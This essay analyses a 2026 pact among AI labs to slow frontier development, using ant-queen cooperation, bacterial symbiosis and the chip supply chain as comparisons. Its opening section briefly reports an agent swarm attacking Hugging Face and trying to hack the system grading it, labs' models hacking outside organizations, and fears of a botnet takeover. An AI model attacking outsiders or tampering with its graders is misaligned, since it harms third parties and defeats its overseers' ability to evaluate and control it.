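On 12 September 2026, the heads of four competing AI developers publicly agreed that development should slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prompted the agreement with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had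 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need government help, because antitrust law might prevent rivals from agreeing to pause, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June.

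*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, but Musk's reply set out no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

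OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if its security work was not good enough by then. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects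 continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

The second essay asked Congress to turn this restraint into law, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and wanted developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They also wrote that OpenAI was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

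### A danger the labs share

The labs faced a common threat. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organizations, and a worse incident at any one of them could bring a political reaction against all of them. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that public restraint may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it has not chosen.

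The outcome of the race is also fairly hard to predict, as the joining rule requires. Amodei described the leading American labs as rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expects the other labs to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab that expected to lose either way would gain less from a truce that preserved the current ranking, though it might still welcome one that slowed the leaders.

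But a safety pact also protects labs that stay outside it, so the better it works, the more tempting it is to stay out. A lone ant queen gets no benefit from the workers in a nest she did not join, but a lab that keeps racing does benefit when its rivals' models cause fewer disasters, because it is less exposed to the harm and the backlash. In the earlier example, suppose other queens' cooperation raised a lone queen's survival from 5 to 9 per cent. She would then do better alone than in a group, where her chance would still be 8 per cent.

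A truce also faces competitors who never joined it. Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, which he put at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a truce used up that lead, its members would be like the ten-queen fire-ant groups, which cooperated but still ended up with fewer workers than a lone queen.

### Automated research and the end of the truce

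Workers make the other queens unnecessary and the nest worth fighting over. AI that can do research could have both effects on labs. The first would be weaker, because rival labs never pooled their labour as queens do. They mostly offer one another restraint, plus some published safety research that automated researchers could replace. The second effect is more serious. A lab whose AI could build its own successor might extend a lead of a few months faster than rivals could respond, and could become confident of winning. It would then be in the position of the strong queen, who rarely benefits from sharing.

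Labs have already automated part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. By November, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without human involvement, but might be able to in the near future. Logan Kilpatrick, a product leader at Google, says the company has seen early signs of the same process.

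Amodei's main proposal addresses this point. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic now waits 14 days. The ant equivalent would be an agreement among the queens to delay their workers. Ants cannot make such an agreement, so the labs have an option that ants lack, and the biology does not rule it out.

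Such a truce would be hard to monitor, however. Ant queens share a nest with their workers, but research automation grows gradually inside each company, where rivals cannot see it. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. A law with outside inspectors could answer that objection in a way that a promise by each company cannot.

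### How well the truce was holding

By early December the evidence was mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic had each given up some development time, though no law required it. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. OpenAI had also taken a first step towards letting rivals observe its progress. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of AI progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that the company then published figures for its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and asked others to do the same. Labs calculate perplexity differently, as Pachocki acknowledged, so the figures are not yet comparable. Even so, a company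 that expected to break the truce soon would have little reason to publish them.

OpenAI also wrote that it wanted an industry in which many companies succeed, rather than a race with a single winner. If it meant this and its rivals agree, they are closer to the harvester ants than to the fire ants, though it is easier to want many winners before any company is in a position to be the only one.

Amodei relies on another force, which he calls a Race to the Top. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and he found that those companies soon took more interest in the practice. Competition for staff can therefore reward restraint even without an agreement. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier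 Essay* that the strategy leads other labs to join the race to develop AI faster as well as the Race to the Top, and that this is not worthwhile if the safety standards at the "top" are still inadequate.

The clearest sign that the truce was weak was how little model releases slowed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol that month, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases broke no promise, since Amodei had said from the start that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. But they show how much competition the truce allowed, just as ant queens in a peaceful nest continue to eat eggs.

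Evaluators were also getting less access than the companies had promised. Zvi reports that the labs had let them in but had not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. The two leading companies disagreed about enforcement. Amodei wanted a regulator that could block dangerous models, while OpenAI's statement did not explain what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

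### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means an industry shapes its rules for its own benefit. When Amodei published his first essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would prove his point. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a related criticism of the second essay. He argued that rules for frontier labs suit companies that can afford many lawyers, and that Amodei doesn't say who would control the regulators. Critics had more to object to in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked and one of the company's lobbyists publicly promised to revise it.

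The timing also drew suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised $81.3 billion, and it announced its delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders never saw the original training date and will not see the new one, so they cannot check whether a pause took place. In its October filing for investors, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

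That filing is also the best evidence that the delay was real because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in it would carry legal risk. Others defend the company's motives. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his colleagues were sincere. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the public is debating AI rules openly. Both companies also did pause without a law, which partly answers Sacks's dare.

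Neither side can prove what Amodei intended, but the ant example suggests that his intent may matter less than both sides assume. A fire-ant queen shares a nest entirely for her own benefit, and her partners also benefit while the danger lasts. A lab that joins a truce to protect its share price or avoid a ban could likewise benefit the other labs. Self-interest threatens the truce when a lab's interests change, for example if the public stops caring about AI accidents or one lab's automated researchers pull ahead.

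### Alliances against model copying

Labs also have a common interest in stopping outsiders from copying their models. A competitor can train a cheaper model on an expensive model's answers. This resembles brood raiding more closely than a rogue agent does, because the raider gains what another colony used its resources to produce. A lab gives up little by sharing warnings about suspicious accounts, and much less than it would by delaying a model. Members can also withhold the information from companies that share nothing in return, which gives those companies a reason to join.

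Such an alliance could outlast the truce over pacing, because better models are more worth copying and the members would still need one another's warnings. It would do little to slow their race, though. Fire-ant queens defend the nest together against usurpers, and three do so better than one, but they still fight one another once the workers emerge.

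## Complementary specialization and the AI supply chain

Rival AI developers, like ant queens sharing a nest, have much the same things to offer one another. But each also depends on a long chain of companies that do very different work, starting with the makers of the machines that print computer chips.

### When specialists outproduce generalists

Suppose two workers each have one unit of effort to divide between tasks A and B, and the output of a task is the square of the effort put into it. If both split their effort evenly, each makes 0.25 of A and 0.25 of B, and together they make 0.5 of each. If one does only A and the other only B, they make 1 of each. If output is instead the square root of effort, they make about 1.41 of each by splitting their effort evenly and still make 1 of each by specializing.

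More generally, if output is effort raised to the power α, two generalists make 2^(1−α) of each task. That is less than 1 only if α is greater than 1. Doubling the effort then more than doubles the output, which biologists call accelerating returns.

*The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (Cooper, Frost and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why returns might accelerate. First, a task may take a lot of resources before it yields any benefit. In some algae related to *Volvox*, for example, a cell has to grow to the size of a whole daughter colony before it can reproduce. Second, two tasks may interfere with each other. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzyme that cyanobacteria use to capture nitrogen, so some species carry out the two tasks in separate cells.

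Even with accelerating returns, identical cells can specialize only once they live in a group, since a solitary cell that gave up photosynthesis would starve. They also need a way to settle which cell does what. In Cooper and colleagues' models, cells that took up roles at random evolved a division of labour only if returns accelerated.

The condition is less strict when cells coordinate. In a 2020 model by Yanni and others, some cells could specialize in helping and others in breeding even under diminishing returns, if each cell shared only with its direct neighbours. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to help going mainly to the breeders, which benefit most from it. This specialization requires a lot of sharing. If returns are linear, a cell in a filament has to give away more than half of what it makes, and a cell in a well-mixed group of ten has to give away more than nine-tenths.

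Partners that differ from the start can benefit from specializing without accelerating returns or a special group structure. Suppose the square-root rule still holds, but one partner makes twice as much A as the other for the same effort, and the other makes twice as much B. An even split then yields about 2.12 of each task, and complete specialization yields 2. Partial specialization does better, yielding about 2.24 when each partner puts four-fifths of its effort into its better task. Cooper and colleagues expect this route to specialization to be common between species and less important among the near-identical members of a clone.

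The economics of trade leads to a similar condition. In *An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade*, Tasoff, Mee and Wang (2015) consider two cells that both need two metabolites, chemicals they use to grow. The first cell can make 2 units of metabolite A or 1 of B from one unit of sugar, and the second can make 1 of A or 2 of B. If they need equal amounts of A and B, a cell on its own makes two-thirds of a unit of each. If each cell makes only the metabolite it is better at making and gives half to the other, both cells get one unit of A and one of B.

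In the model, trade can benefit both cells only if their ratios of productivity differ, a difference economists call comparative advantage. If both cells could make twice as much A as B, they would gain nothing from trading, even if one were ten times as productive as the other. An accompanying experiment with *E. coli* tested a different prediction, about the trade-off between a strain's growth and its share of the population.

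### An insect and its two bacteria

The glassy-winged sharpshooter is an insect that feeds on xylem sap, the watery fluid that plants draw up from their roots. The sap has few vitamins and almost none of the essential amino acids, which animals need but cannot make. Two kinds of bacteria inside the insect supply the missing nutrients.

Wu, Daugherty and colleagues (2006), in *Metabolic Complementarity and Genomics of the Dual Bacterial Symbiosis of Sharpshooters*, set out to sequence only *Baumannia*, one of the two bacteria that live in sharpshooters. They expected to find many of the genes that *Buchnera* uses to make amino acids for aphids, but most were missing. Instead, 83 of its 605 genes were for making vitamins and related compounds. They then searched the DNA left over from the sequencing and found 32 genes for making essential amino acids, 31 of which belonged to the second bacterium,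 *Sulcia*.

The two sets of abilities hardly overlap. Histidine is the only essential amino acid that *Baumannia* appears to make without outside help, and the only one for which the researchers found several steps missing in *Sulcia*. The bacteria seem to supply each other as well as the insect. *Sulcia* can probably make homoserine, which *Baumannia* needs to make the amino acid methionine.

Wu and colleagues inferred these roles from genes, with only part of the *Sulcia* genome, and did not observe the exchange. Later work supports the general picture. *Genome-Wide Transcriptional Dynamics in the Companion Bacterial Symbionts of the Glassy-Winged Sharpshooter* (Bennett and Chong, 2017) describes the pair as supplying all ten essential amino acids. According to *Distribution, Vertical Transmission, and Cooperative Mechanisms of Obligate Symbiotic Bacteria*, *Sulcia* usually makes eight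 and its partner two. In spittlebugs the split is seven and three, and in some planthoppers *Sulcia* makes only three and a different partner makes seven.

That variation suggests that the difference between the insect and its bacteria is older than the difference between the two bacteria. The insect could never make these amino acids, so it could benefit from the bacteria from the start. The bacteria may have been much more alike when they met, since free-living relatives of *Baumannia* such as *E. coli* can make all ten. They probably became complementary later, inside a host that needed only one supplier of each nutrient. Unrelated organisms that start out similar can therefore come to specialize, but these two bacteria did so while sharing a host that passed both of them on in its eggs.

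### From lithography to the user

The AI industry's counterpart to this nutrient exchange is its supply chain. Each company sells the next one something that would be slow, expensive or impossible for the buyer to make itself.

| Link | Leading firms | Share | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | About 94% of all machines, and every machine of the most advanced type | No alternative for the most advanced chips |
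| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% | Very hard, as rivals lack the capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all of it between them | Hard, with only three suppliers |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then AMD, Google and Amazon | Nvidia has the majority | Possible, but developers must rework their software |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | About three-fifths between them in 2025 | Fairly easy to replace one, hard to do without all three |
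| Model training | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | No agreed measure | Easy for many customers |
| Distribution | Apple, Google, Microsoft | Apple's and Google's systems run nearly all smartphones | Hard, because users rarely switch |

The hardest firm to replace is ASML, a Dutch company at the start of the chain that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) gives an estimate of 94 per cent for its market share. ASML is also the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the most advanced chips require. It sold 17 of these in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

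ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, although it intends to raise capacity by 30 per cent in each of those years. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that some customers already want to order machines for the end of the decade. ASML also depends on its customers. Taiwan and South Korea, home to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, accounted for 63 per cent of its equipment sales in the quarter.

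TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others, held 64.4 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in 2024 and 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Its share reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint, puts it at 73 per cent, with Samsung at 7. Both firms count chips of every sort, including those in phones and televisions, so their figures probably understate how much AI developers rely on TSMC.

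Accelerating returns would produce a rise like this. A chip plant costs billions of dollars before it makes anything, and the firm with the most orders can spread that cost over the most chips. But TSMC was also ahead in the processes that AI chips need when demand for them took off, and the share figures are not enough to separate the two causes.

The chip plants that matter most to AI are running at full capacity. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC was using all of its capacity for 3- and 5-nanometre chips, two of its most advanced types. *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, quotes the semiconductor commentator Lu Hsing-chih, who estimates that TSMC is using 96 per cent of its total capacity and will reach 100 per cent by the end of the year. TSMC could still increase output in 2026 by using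 its existing plants more fully, but he argues that in 2027 it will have to add at least a fifth more capacity, and that its capital spending could rise from $62 billion to $93 billion or more. Samsung, the obvious alternative, is still trying to increase the proportion of usable chips from its most advanced process.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Only three companies make it in quantity. One of them, Samsung, also makes the base layer of its memory stacks in its own contract chipmaking arm. This part of the chain is growing particularly fast, and ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to rise by about 75 per cent in 2026.

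Companies further along the supply chain are easier to replace. Nvidia's position in chip design depends on its software as well as its processors, because developers have spent years writing code for that software. But Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so an alternative exists. A large developer can also rent computing from several cloud companies at once, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

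At the far end of the supply chain, Apple shows how easily a distributor can change its model supplier. It connected ChatGPT to its assistant Siri in December 2024, and in January 2026 it chose Google's Gemini as the basis for a new version. Apple could do that because the two models do much the same job, but it could not have replaced TSMC in the same way.

### Partners along the chain, rivals at the end of it

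One way to tell partners from rivals is by whether one company gains or loses when the other improves. If TSMC makes cheaper chips, Anthropic can train larger models and has more to sell. If Anthropic's models improve, more people use them, and TSMC gets more orders. The two companies are complements, like the sharpshooter and its bacteria. But if OpenAI releases a better model at the same price, Anthropic loses customers. The two developers sell substitutes, so the division-of-labour argument gives them no reason to join.

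Sharing suppliers doesn't make AI developers partners. All the leading developers want TSMC to build more plants, and they might lobby together for that. But while the plants are full, a wafer used for one developer's chips can't be used for another's, so the shared supply chain adds more to their rivalry as supply tightens. Two symbionts that feed on the same host compete in the same way.

Developers could escape this if they became different enough to need one another, and in 2025 there were signs that they were at least becoming different. OpenAI found that only about 4 per cent of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans concerned programming, while Anthropic found that 36 per cent of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about computing and mathematics, mostly coding. These counts are not strictly comparable, partly because OpenAI's left out companies that build its models into their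 own software. The developers' sources of revenue also differed. OpenAI's finance chief said in October 2024 that consumers supplied about 75 per cent of its revenue, and a year later Anthropic said that businesses supplied about 80 per cent of its own.

But the specialities did not stay separate for long. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in May and Google with Gemini CLI in June. In science, Google DeepMind had a long lead with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes for scientists. A general model can move into a new field with some extra training and a new product built around it, whereas the bacterium *Sulcia* cannot start making vitamins even if doing so would be advantageous.

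An experiment with digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, gives one reason to expect this crowding. In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) studied groups of programs that could perform five logic tasks. The two easiest tasks doubled the speed at which a program ran, and therefore copied itself. The next two tripled it, and the hardest quadrupled it. When programs competed only within their groups, the average group performed 0.77 of the five tasks. When the researchers also let groups that performed a wider variety of tasks replace other groups, the average rose to 4.51.

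Nobody replaces whole AI industries according to how varied they are, so the first condition is closer to the developers' situation. But the comparison probably makes specialization look harder than it is. The experiment set a fixed reward for each task, while in a market each new coding product makes coding less profitable and neglected fields more attractive. Competition alone can therefore lead companies to specialize in different fields to some extent.

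If developers stayed specialized, one in coding, another in consumer products and a third in science, they would take fewer customers from each other, which would make a truce easier to keep. But they would still not be partners. A business that used Claude for code and ChatGPT for correspondence would resemble an insect with two kinds of bacteria, each feeding the host. The sharpshooter's bacteria also seem to feed each other, which the developers don't do. If Anthropic disappeared, the business would need a new coding tool, and OpenAI would have an opportunity to supply it.

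AI developers could in principle trade with one another. For example, OpenAI could buy Anthropic's better coding tool and sell Anthropic something that OpenAI does better. But the leading companies forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude Code. That same month, the two companies published the results of testing each other's models for safety flaws. Both could benefit from this exchange, since an outsider can find faults that a company misses in its own model, but neither needed the other's tests to train its next model.

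Comparative advantage would not protect a weak developer from going out of business. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at making everything. *Paradoxes in leaky microbial trade* found that when reproducing cells trade metabolites, both types benefit at any given moment, but a type that makes both metabolites more efficiently always grows faster, until the other is gone. A company can also disappear, which a country rarely does. A developer that trails in every field could profit from trading with the leader for years and still lose its investors, its staff and eventually its place at the frontier.

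### Moving into each other's work

While the developers crowd into the same fields, companies along the supply chain have been taking on their suppliers' and customers' work. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom, a chip company, announced plans to deploy OpenAI-designed chips that would draw a total of 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors. Google has designed its own processors, called TPUs, for about a decade. Amazon also designs AI chips, and has sold its own Nova models since December 2024. In August 2025 Microsoft, for years OpenAI's main source of computing, released a large language model it had trained itself.

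Chip companies have moved in the opposite direction. Nvidia trains and releases its own models, called Nemotron, and has bought software companies, including Run:ai, whose product divides work among processors. Even ASML, at the other end of the supply chain from model developers, has invested in one, the French company Mistral AI. A rise in the value of that investment added about €510 million to ASML's profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

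According to the returns argument, these companies are giving up some of the benefit of specialization, though the largest may lose little. A custom chip has a high upfront cost, so it once made sense to leave design to a company with many customers, but a developer that needs millions of chips can spread that cost over its own orders. Firms also have a motive that cells lack, since a supplier charges more than its costs and a company that makes its own chips keeps the difference. Such a company also no longer has to worry that the supplier will serve a rival first.

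Such moves reduce a developer's dependence on one link in the supply chain, but not on the link before it. OpenAI's chip replaces some of Nvidia's, but Broadcom, like Nvidia, relies on TSMC for advanced fabrication. Evertiq notes that Google's TPUs also add to the demand for advanced chipmaking. A developer that designs its own chips therefore still competes for the same manufacturing capacity.

AI developers can also compete with their suppliers. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Google also owns part of Anthropic and competes with it for customers. When a business moves from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a customer, but part of what the business pays Anthropic goes to Google as rent for the chips.

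## Mutual dependence: how partners lose the ability to live apart

A mitochondrion cannot leave its host cell because it has lost the genes it would need to live alone. Anthropic, by contrast, could move some of its work to another supplier's chips, at a cost, if Google raised the rent on its own. Biologists understand fairly well how partners lose the ability to live apart, and in one famous case a biologist watched it happen. The partner that becomes dependent may have gained nothing at the start.

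### How *Buchnera* lost its genes

Aphids drink phloem sap, which is rich in sugar but low in essential amino acids. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives in special cells inside the aphid, makes the missing ones. The aphid gives it shelter, energy and non-essential amino acids, some of which the bacterium uses as raw material.

Shuji Shigenobu and colleagues published the genome of the bacterium *Buchnera* in 2000. It has about 641,000 base pairs, the letters of DNA, and fewer than 600 genes for proteins. *E. coli*, a free-living relative, has about 4.6 million base pairs and more than 4,000 genes. *Buchnera* has kept most of the genes for making the amino acids the aphid needs and lost most of the genes for making those the aphid supplies. It has also lost many genes for building its outer surface and for responding to changes around it.

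Symbiotic bacteria start to lose a gene when their host supplies what the gene used to provide. A bacterium whose copy breaks then does no worse than its neighbours, so natural selection stops removing broken copies. One of them eventually spreads by chance through the whole population, and later mutations delete what is left of it. A free-living bacterium might pick up a working copy from other bacteria, but *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, rarely meets any. After enough of these losses, it can no longer survive outside an aphid.

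West and colleagues point out that in small asexual populations, chance can also eliminate genes that are mildly useful. If losing a gene lowers a bacterium's reproduction by 0.1 per cent, selection will almost certainly eliminate the mutant from a population of 100 million. But only a few bacteria pass from a mother aphid to each of her young, so the bacterial population behaves like a much smaller one. If it behaves like a population of 100, the mutant is about nine-tenths as likely to take over as one with a mutation that has no effect on reproduction.

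Hosts lose abilities as well. West and colleagues cite oligochaete worms that rely on symbionts to deal with their waste, and *Acropora* corals that no longer make the amino acid cysteine. The aphid, like the sharpshooter, probably never had the abilities its symbionts provide. It needs *Buchnera* because its food would not otherwise sustain it. When researchers kill the bacteria with antibiotics, aphids grow poorly and have few or no young.

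A symbiont can keep losing genes until it can no longer make a nutrient its host needs by itself. In the cedar aphid, the bacterium *Buchnera* has a genome of only about 420,000 base pairs and can no longer make the amino acid tryptophan alone. It carries out the first steps, and a second bacterium, *Serratia*, carries out the rest, so the aphid now needs both.

### Dependence in the laboratory

In 1966 the biologist Kwang Jeon found that bacteria had infected his laboratory amoebae, with tens of thousands in each cell. Many amoebae died and the others grew slowly, but Jeon kept the survivors. Within a few years they could not live without the infection. Jeon and a colleague showed this in 1976 by moving the nucleus of an infected amoeba into an uninfected cell that had lost its own nucleus. The new cell was viable only if live bacteria were present. But the bacteria could still live in other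 strains of amoeba.

Jeon's laboratory later found a likely reason. The infected amoebae had stopped making their own version of an enzyme that cells use in many reactions, and relied on the bacteria's version instead. This was a single infection, so we can't infer from it how often parasites become indispensable, but it shows that they can do so quickly.

Two species can also come to depend on each other without any genetic change. Erik Hom and Andrew Murray, in *Niche Engineering Demonstrates a Latent Capacity for Fungal-Algal Mutualism* (2014), sealed baker's yeast and the alga *Chlamydomonas* in a container with glucose and nitrite. The yeast broke down the glucose and released carbon dioxide, which the alga needed for photosynthesis. The alga turned the nitrite into ammonia, which the yeast used for nitrogen. Neither could grow alone under those conditions, but the dependence came from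 the seal and the choice of nutrients. Fresh air gives the alga another source of carbon dioxide, and the yeast would not need the alga if the medium contained ammonia.

Selection can also favour dependence directly. In *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (2012), Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser considered functions that use up a cell's resources and whose benefits leak out to neighbours. The name refers to the queen of spades, which players of the card game Hearts try to avoid. Their main example is *Prochlorococcus*, a very common marine bacterium that lacks an enzyme for destroying hydrogen peroxide. Other microbes remove this poison from the water around it. A cell that loses the gene saves the resources needed to make the enzyme and is still protected, so the mutants spread until only just enough producers are left. The producers help the others only as a by-product of protecting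 themselves, so no selection for cooperation is necessary.

### Dependence without harmony

A partner may be unable to leave a relationship that harms it. Wilmsen and Kost mention the contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils. The cancer cells form their own line of descent but cannot live without a host, which they usually kill.

In *Symbiosis Through Exploitation and the Merger of Lineages in Evolution* (1998), Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann showed that even exploitation can produce a merger. Their model has two species that can live apart, one of which takes resources from the other. Evolution can change how much each species loses to its partner and how often the two reproduce together, which is very rare at first. The victim evolves defences that make it worse at living alone. If free-living members of both species eventually die faster than they reproduce, only the pairs persist, and the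 partners always reproduce together, though the exploitation need not stop. The model shows mathematically that mergers can begin this way, but it gives little evidence of how often real ones did.

Economists call a similar problem hold-up. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described it in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). Suppose a developer can spend $70 million adapting its software to one supplier's chips. Doing so will save it $100 million if it stays with those chips, but only $20 million if it moves to others. Once it has spent the money, the supplier can raise its price by up to $80 million before the developer would do better to switch. If they bargain and split that $80 million evenly, the developer keeps $60 million of savings and loses $10 million overall. A developer that expects this will not adapt its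 software, even though adapting it would produce a combined net gain of $30 million.

A contract that fixes the price in advance prevents hold-up if it covers everything the supplier could later change. Ownership is the other standard remedy, since a developer that owned the chip company would have nobody to bargain with. The drawback, as Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986, is that whoever gives up ownership has less reason to invest in the relationship. Economists disagree about how often hold-up happens. Their textbook example is General Motors' 1926 purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body, but Ronald Coase examined the historical record and concluded that Fisher had not held General Motors up.

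### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and Microsoft's with OpenAI, in a January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The cloud companies had received equity, revenue-sharing rights, and some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. FTC staff warned that contracts and technical ties could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and that the cloud companies could learn sensitive information about the developers.

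Anthropic's obligations have since grown far beyond the money it received. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon had invested $13 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports about $18 billion. Anthropic must spend at least six times the higher figure with Amazon by 2036. The table lists the terms for Anthropic's five main suppliers, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* took from the company's IPO prospectus. For Google, the table uses the higher amount that Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports from a November amendment.

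| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | To mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
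| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less of Amazon's or Google's computing than it promised to buy, it must pay the difference. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchases, excluding equipment leases such as Broadcom's, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. By 10 November 2026, its total commitments came to about $900.9 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

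These minimums also protect the suppliers from hold-up. Amazon has built a data-centre campus, Rainier, to train and run Anthropic's models. Without a firm contract, Anthropic could have waited until the campus was finished and then demanded a lower price. The danger is greater for specialized chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* quotes a credit analyst, Andrew Giudici, who says TPUs are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's processors because fewer customers can use them. To get lenders to finance one $63 billion purchase, Broadcom had to promise to cover part of their losses, up to $43 billion, if Anthropic stopped paying.

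This may explain why the only contract in the table that is easy to leave is for Nvidia chips, which many other companies would rent. It can't be the whole explanation, since Microsoft also supplies Nvidia chips and its contract is much harder to leave.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic does little to prevent a squeeze. Hindustan Times puts the economic stake at roughly 9 per cent, excluding notes that could convert into more shares. If Amazon extracted an extra dollar from Anthropic, it would lose only about 9 cents through that stake. The investment also doesn't give Amazon control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and Mint reports that Amazon has no board seat.

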